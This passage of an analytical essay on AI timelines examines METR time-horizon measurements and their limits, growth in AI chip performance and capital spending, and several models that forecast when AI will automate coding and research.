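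How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to solve five real problems from METR's own code than the staff who maintained it. The AI models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, so a horizon seems to measure the work of a skilled newcomer. If the same ratio held today, 27 hours for a newcomer would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours for an employee who knew the code. At the current pace, AI would reach any given horizon 8 to 15 months later if tasks were measured by the employee's time instead. Five problems is a very small sample, though, and unfamiliarity may hold AI agents back less now that they can read a large codebase quickly.

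Companies' records of their own AI use pose a harder challenge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' scores on Epoch's index into predicted METR horizons and compared these with 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the predictions were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies a horizon on real work of about 12 minutes.

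Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's 50% horizon in November was 27 hours, so its 80% horizon was presumably under 7 hours. Naam's 26.7 hours therefore looks about four times too long, even for METR's tasks. If the same correction applied to the matched models, the gap would still be eight- to tenfold.

Impossible tasks could account for more of it, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose no one can do 15% of the tasks in a company's records. To reach 80% overall, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others. With β = 1, that cuts its 80% horizon from *h*/4 to *h*/16, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%. Nobody has shown that 15% is the right figure, but an 80% horizon on unfiltered work is very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks.

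A constant gap would only delay the dates, and even a factor of 33 would delay them by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more worrying claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, dates based on METR's doubling time will be far too early for real work. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but more data of this kind could.

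### Success half the time

Few employers want work that fails half the time. Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, at the old pace, models would do tasks with 80% success 14 months after they could do them with 50% success. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lag is about 7 months, so requiring 80% success doesn't change the forecast very much.

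On the curve with β equal to 1, the horizon at a 99% success rate is one ninety-ninth of the 50% horizon, or 16 minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is 27 hours. That gap is almost seven doublings, or two years at the current pace. These figures are only what the curve implies. Kwa and colleagues didn't think they could measure success rates of 95% or more, because that would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors.

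How much a 50% failure rate matters also depends on which attempts fail. If every attempt at every task has an independent 50% chance of success, and somebody can recognise a good answer, then three attempts will produce one 87.5% of the time. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying is useless. Opus 4.6 seems to fall between these cases. Of 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Retrying would have helped with the ten it solved only sometimes. It would help much less in work where bad answers are hard to tell from good ones.

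### Few long tasks and few human times

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if it has tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

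The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did for its November update, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Every extrapolation relies on the longest tasks, which had the least data in the January set. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

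Witkin objects to how METR measured human completion times. The times come from only about three successful attempts per task, many by people in METR staff's professional networks. METR paid participants by the hour, which rewarded working slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. Models may also have memorised some solutions, since about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's set had public solutions.

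Witkin's readers replied that the doubling time is what matters, and that it wouldn't change if every human time were too long by the same factor. That is true, but errors that vary with a task's length can change it. Kwa and colleagues saw a possible example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, while on METR's own tasks the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. They suspected that the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench had guessed too low for the easiest problems, which makes weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

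ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much problems with the human task times affect METR's results. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

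I find this fairly reassuring about the trend, because changing today's horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by only about four months at the current pace. The analysis couldn't test whether more skilled people had done the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and true growth would be faster. Witkin suspects an error in the other direction, since specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's testers did.

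### Judgement and slow feedback

Models are weaker at work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to measure this weakness. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

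This matters because choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are a large part of research. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these skills because developers need a quick, reliable signal of success to train on, and choosing a research direction doesn't provide one.

Still, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide steady improvement, so a record with no useful designs is weak evidence of how far away the first useful one is. No one has yet measured a doubling time for judgement, so for now the dates in the table apply only to work with checkable answers.

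### Whether any finite horizon is human-level

If an AI could complete, with at least 50% success, *every* task that human experts can, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate wouldn't fall below 50% at any task length. Kwa and colleagues point out that exponential growth never reaches infinity. If such a system is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, and a straight line on METR's chart will give too late a date for it, or no date at all.

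But people don't have infinite horizons on these tasks either. In the two collections of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, partly because METR encouraged people to give up when a task was taking too long. A fairer standard would compare AI and human success rates at every task length.

This comparison can give very different results for a person and an AI with the same horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports an analysis by Hamilton, which found that success falls with task length much more gradually for people than for the best models. Hamilton modeled the probability of success on a task of length *t* as *p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the scale and a smaller κ means a slower decline. The estimates of κ were about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for models.

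Suppose a person and a model both succeed half the time at eight-hour tasks, and the model's κ is 0.75. On 48-minute tasks, the model would succeed 88% of the time and the person 74%. On 80-hour tasks, the model would succeed only 2% of the time and the person 20%. A model could therefore exceed people's 50% horizon while remaining far worse than they are at long projects.

In practice, forecasters choose a finite threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long, so an AI with a month-long horizon might learn a job as they do. It might then manage longer projects as a series of shorter ones. This works well when someone can plan the whole project in advance, but a year of research is harder to split into twelve separate months because the second month's work depends on the first month's results.

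## Cheaper specialised chips and growing investment

The trends in loss and time horizons both come from years when the compute available to developers grew several-fold annually. Kwa and colleagues warned that horizons might grow more slowly if that growth stopped. Compute has grown because chips do more work per dollar and companies spend far more on them. Chips could keep improving for a long time, but spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for more than a few years unless the economy starts to grow much faster.

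### What AI chips do better than ordinary ones

An ordinary computer processor (CPU) does complex calculations one after another, very quickly. *The AI Hardware Primer* explains that a graphics chip (GPU) does a huge number of simple calculations at the same time because drawing images takes millions of them.

Neural networks require the same kind of computation. If a layer has 10,000 neurons with 10,000 inputs each, computing the weighted sums takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. No neuron's sum depends on another's in the same layer, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could do all the multiplications at once. Mathematically, the layer multiplies a matrix (a grid of weights) by a list of inputs.

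After GPUs proved effective for image recognition, Google designed the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that does little except multiply matrices, and began using it in 2015. Nvidia added similar circuits, called tensor cores, to its GPUs in 2017, so the two kinds of chip are now much more alike.

AI chips also save work by using less precise numbers. Networks tolerate this because each neuron adds up thousands of products, so small rounding errors tend to cancel. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore made chips about four times as fast, but developers already use 8 or 4 bits and have little or no room to go lower. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed at a constant 16 bits has risen by 36%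 a year.

Arithmetic units need a steady supply of data, so memory has to be close and fast. Suppose a chip does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reads 3 trillion bytes a second from memory, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, and runs a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds, but reading all the parameters takes 17 milliseconds. If the chip served one user, its arithmetic units would be idle over 99% of the time. Operators avoid this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Large models also run across many chips that constantly exchange results, so the links between chips have to be fast too.

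Counting operations per second can therefore understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Forecasters have also proposed more radical replacements. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's electrical pulses, optical chips calculate with light, and quantum computers use quantum states to solve certain problems faster. But the large majority of the world's AI compute still comes from digital chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The growth rates below don't depend on any of the three alternatives succeeding.

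### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that, since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It measures performance as a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so lower precision alone doesn't count as an improvement.

The improvement comes in bursts. It was only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close variants. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The three-year average matches the longer trend. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is also an improvement of 49%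 a year over nine years.

Another Epoch AI series gives 37% a year, mainly because it uses the release prices of leading chips and includes each chip's share of the server around it, whereas the 49% series leaves out the server and gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent most on. The two series also use different price indices to correct for inflation. The 49% figure is better for working out what the money spent on chips has bought, while the 37% figure more closely reflects what a complete machine costs. The two don't clearly conflict, since 37% is just inside the interval around 49%.

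Both series reflect pricing as well as chip quality. In the 49% series, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. But the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition cut that margin, compute would get cheaper even without a better chip. Shortages make compute more expensive. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

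### From chip sales to training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of chips bought | 1.49-fold | 20 months |
| New AI compute sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5-fold | 5 months |

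The compute sold is the money spent multiplied by what each dollar buys. Spending on chips must therefore be growing by about

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7-fold a year.

The companies' financial filings support this figure. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023. That total includes buildings and warehouses as well as chips, so the match is only approximate.

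Developers train AI systems on their accumulated stock of chips. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold every year, the total stock of computing power eventually grows at the same rate, and chips sold in the past year provide 60% of it. A company that stopped buying chips for a year would therefore fall far behind, even if all its old chips still worked.

Training compute has grown even faster in the past. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months after 2012, or grew about 11-fold a year. The two estimates cover different kinds of models, but the drop from 11-fold to 5-fold is a reason to be cautious about assuming today's rate will last a decade.

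### How training can outgrow supply

The compute used in the largest training runs is growing about twice as fast as the compute sold. Developers have managed this by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months makes little sense, because a developer could do better by waiting for improved chips and methods and then starting a shorter run.

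Suppose the release date is fixed and a run takes *T* years. Starting earlier gives more training time but means using older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful training is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*),

which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

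If Epoch AI's trend continues, training runs will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The later part of that range looks more likely now. The forum user gw notes that outside estimates of the length of the largest runs are usually three to four months. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, reaching 8.6 months from there would take another two to three years. When runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

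Another factor of about 1.4 a year remains after allowing for longer runs. Some of it may come from keeping chips busier, which Epoch AI estimates from limited data to contribute about 1.1-fold a year. Some may only reflect growth rates that cover different periods. The rest has to come from using a larger fraction of the available compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this "cannot go on indefinitely".

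Training runs could still grow considerably by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other known run when Epoch AI compiled its key findings. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, the run would need about 160,000 H100s for three months. That is about 1% of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025, which were equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s.

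The companies have much less room than this suggests, because they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run like Grok 4's would take a tenth of them for three months. OpenAI could raise that fraction, but only by giving up revenue or research. It needs more chips in total to keep training, customer service and research all growing.

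OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Together, the two companies had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

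After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, total spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold (4/1.49) every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029.

### What the largest companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending at the four largest investors. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

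| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarter's total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Not all of it was for AI, and Amazon's figure includes about $28 billion outside its cloud computing division. At Google, about 65% of the technical investment went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres.

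Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be a rise of only about 37%, well below the recent trend. Analysts expect even less growth after that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the large cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that is right, growth in new compute will fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, because it will come only from improvements in chips.

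The analysts' forecasts deserve some doubt. At the start of 2026 they expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for the year, but by July they expected $730 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Their forecasts may flatten several years out mostly because few analysts want to guess that far ahead. Still, the people who price these companies aren't assuming 70% growth for the rest of the decade.

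### Where the money comes from

Until recently, these companies could pay for data centres from the cash their businesses brought in. That cash has been growing by about 23% a year, while capital spending has been growing by 70%. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake the cash coming in around the third quarter of 2026. Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative that quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta, and it was Amazon's second negative quarter in a row. Epoch AI's trend lines had put this point in early 2027 for Google and late 2027 for Meta, so both reached it earlier than projected, although a European Commission fine and payments for inventory also reduced Google's figure. Across the four companies, free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

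The companies are still profitable and can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the programme. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover losses on most of the money lent for them if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest part of that debt, and 8.5% on another $4.5 billion lent without Broadcom's protection.

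This is good evidence that lenders will finance the next round of growth, but weaker evidence that they will finance later rounds. Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt, and both make money when Anthropic uses more of the chips they supply. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the borrower would struggle to repay just as its guarantors were losing sales.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, for a total of nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI's lower estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt would still put the total at about $6 trillion.

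The two views are compatible if one concerns the next year or two and the other concerns the end of the decade. World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output. If it grows 1.7-fold a year, it will reach 10% of today's output in a little over four years. No lender can finance that for long unless AI is producing enormous income by then.

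### Power, memory and factories

Money also can't instantly buy electricity or factories. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so if sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold.

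So far, builders have kept up. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. With training runs also lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the compute used for training at a single site could grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the recent trend.

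Keeping up this pace will be hard. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a bigger site first, the largest site's capacity will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year. Developers could still train one model across several sites, but they would need fast long-distance links between them.

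Memory may be a tighter limit than power. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the most binding constraint on chip production in late 2025. A running model has to read its parameters repeatedly, so a memory shortage limits how many copies developers can run, even if they have spare arithmetic units. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time.

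One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on silicon. Both companies can expand, and AI may eventually help engineers design chips and equipment faster, but output can grow only as fast as the slowest supplier. Delays are already reducing investment. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, though its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

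A war or blockade around Taiwan would do far more damage than any of these shortages, because it could stop most of the world's production of AI chips at once. None of the growth rates above include this risk.

### The supply of text

Under the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, developers who use ten times more compute should train on about three times more text. The Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch AI's research, estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good training text and projects that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. That estimate is about a hundred times the 2022 one used in the Direct Approach, which suggests how uncertain such figures are.

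At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

about 54 times the compute of Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, developers would get there two and a half years after Grok 4, around the start of 2028. But many developers use smaller models and more text per parameter to save on running costs. At 200 tokens per parameter, the text runs out at a tenth of that compute, which the trend would already have reached in 2026.

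Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress. In the original loss formula, the penalty for limited data is 0.163 for Chinchilla and 0.036 for a model trained on 300 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, more text could reduce the loss by at most 0.036, but a larger network could still reduce the separate penalty for limited model size. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. If a second pass were as useful as new text, they could double both the data and the model, which would quadruple the compute they could use at a given ratio of tokens to parameters. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers more than it needs new text. So the stock of text looks like a weaker limit than chips or money, at least for skills that a program can check.

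### Better algorithms and effective compute

The other part of effective compute is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at about threefold a year for training, with a range of 2- to 6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Its estimate dropped to about threefold after it included only open models, to limit the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

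The three numbers measure different things, so their similarity is less reassuring than it looks. Running a model more cheaply isn't the same as training it more cheaply. Epoch AI has also warned that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates almost tenfold, and that training efficiency might actually be improving tenfold or more each year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a far higher estimate. It looks at the least compute anyone has needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had, so it measures how fast followers can catch up. Followers have an easier job than the leader because they know the goal is reachable and can often train on a stronger model's answers. Threefold is therefore the better starting point for forecasting when the best models will reach a new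 level, although the drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may mean that this figure is already out of date.

Multiplying threefold by the growth in training compute gives

5 × 3 = 15-fold growth in effective compute a year.

Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's two ranges gives 8-fold growth (4 × 2), and multiplying the high ends gives 36-fold growth (6 × 6). The table shows how the central figure falls if different sources of growth stop, assuming algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

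| What happens to training compute | Its growth per year | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 5-fold | 15-fold | 2.6 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 11-fold | 2.9 years |
| It grows only as fast as new compute sold | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.4 years |
| Spending also stops growing | 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |

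Effective compute grows quickly even in the last row, but algorithmic progress probably wouldn't stay at threefold a year if compute slowed that much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. With no growth in compute, those methods would have produced much smaller gains. If algorithmic progress fell to twofold a year, effective compute in the last row would grow only threefold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take over six years.

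The first two rows look plausible through about 2028, because companies have already planned the sites and lenders are still willing to lend. After that, the lower rows become more likely unless AI earns enough to support investment on a scale no industry has reached.

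## Turning trends into forecast dates

A single trend gives a single date, but forecasters are unsure both how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. They can express this uncertainty by giving each quantity a range and combining the ranges into a probability for each year. Those probabilities are no more reliable than the guesses used to produce them.

### From ranges to probabilities

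The wait for a milestone, in years, is the number of factors of ten by which effective compute must still grow, divided by the number of factors of ten it grows each year. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs 100, 1,000 or 1,000,000 times today's effective compute, and that effective compute will grow about 3-, 10- or 30-fold a year. If the three requirements are equally likely, and so are the three growth rates, there are nine equally likely waits.

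| Effective compute needed | 3-fold growth | 10-fold growth | 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 4 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12 years | 6 years | 4 years |

The median wait is 4 years. The chance of waiting 2 years or less is one in three, and the chance of waiting 12 years is one in nine. Setting every input to its middle value gives 3 years, so running a model on its median settings doesn't always give the median forecast.

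Real models draw thousands of combinations at random from smooth ranges, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. They can also include feedback, in which AI that helps with research raises the growth rate. Better measurements of the inputs can move the forecast by a decade. The Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, gave 2040 when he built it. With growth rates measured since then, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

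### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's own model, from December 2025, simulates the leading AI company in three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they reach a length that the forecaster thinks is enough. Kokotajlo originally required three years of human work at 80% success. The model then adjusts the trend. Growth in compute and staff will probably slow, which delays the date, while AI's own contribution to research brings it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also take less progress than the last, as it eventually must if AI is to reach an infinite horizon.

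Small changes to that last assumption change the forecast date a lot. If one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes only 5% less, it becomes infinite after 80 months. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a steady exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

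The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has the research taste of the best human. Taste is valuable because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. AI Futures Project forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much out of each experiment as a typical researcher. Once AI does all the coding, faster coding helps less and less, so the length of this stage depends heavily on how good AI's taste is by then and how quickly it improves.

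In the third stage, AI does all the research. Some simulated runs go from there to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the model's output. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The adjusted forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching that milestone by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

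### METR's eight-parameter alternative

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, worried that one of them, the speed-up in horizon growth, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 by itself. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, describes Kwa's replacement, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its two equations are

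d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*).

*S* is software efficiency, *C* is compute, *L* is human labour, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if AI can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to progress, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises after that.

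Kwa guessed that AI could do 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026. Going from the midpoint of that range, 37.5%, to 99% would take about two million times more effective compute, using the middle of Kwa's range for 1/*v*. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If that growth stays constant, AI reaches 99% in 5.7 years, around autumn 2031. With Epoch AI's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, the same calculation gives early 2033.

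In Kwa's full simulations, where growth in compute slows after 2029, the median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, though the same note also gives mid-2032. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

Kwa deliberately chose several assumptions that delay the date. In the model, AI never automates everything, and a company can't make up for a slow human task by doing more of the automated ones. The model also leaves out any separate gain from superhuman taste. It is more optimistic in assuming that extra compute can make up for scarce labour without limit. The results depend most on β and *v*, but even with β at 0.9, close to the top of its range, the median moves only to 2034.

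Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Kwa describes the wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find nothing new to spend resources on. This exception is serious because spending trends make the slowdown in compute quite likely. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. The model is also hard to check against the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

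### Extrapolating how much AI helps programmers

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the work people get done per unit of time. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used it for a forecast that needs only three numbers. Uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

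Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 for coding at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. That takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
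| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| Uplift of 10 is enough | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 is needed | 25 months | September 2028 |

Of the three numbers, the required uplift affects the forecast date least. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, because forecasters disagree about whether coding needs a horizon of one month or many years. The current uplift and its doubling time are much less certain. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, and their surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Those figures give a forecast of May 2027. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, and a doubling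 time of 10 months give early 2032.

Lifland and colleagues set the requirement in two other ways, by time horizon and by the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But the same people guessed all the inputs, and the methods share the model's assumptions about how fast AI improves, so all three could easily be wrong in the same direction.

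### How the team's dates moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted to work through a plausible scenario from start to finish because hardly anyone else had.

The authors' mode, the single year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, was 2027, but many readers took this as the date by which the authors expected AGI. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The mode usually comes before the median in such forecasts, because AI can't arrive earlier than today but could be delayed by decades. Newspapers later compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median of about 2030, which made the change look larger than it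 was, as the AI Futures Project points out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at every step will tend to predict dates that are too early. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 20% chance of a six-month delay. No delay is the most likely outcome at each step, but the chance of having no delays in the whole project is only 11%, and the average total delay is a year.

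| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
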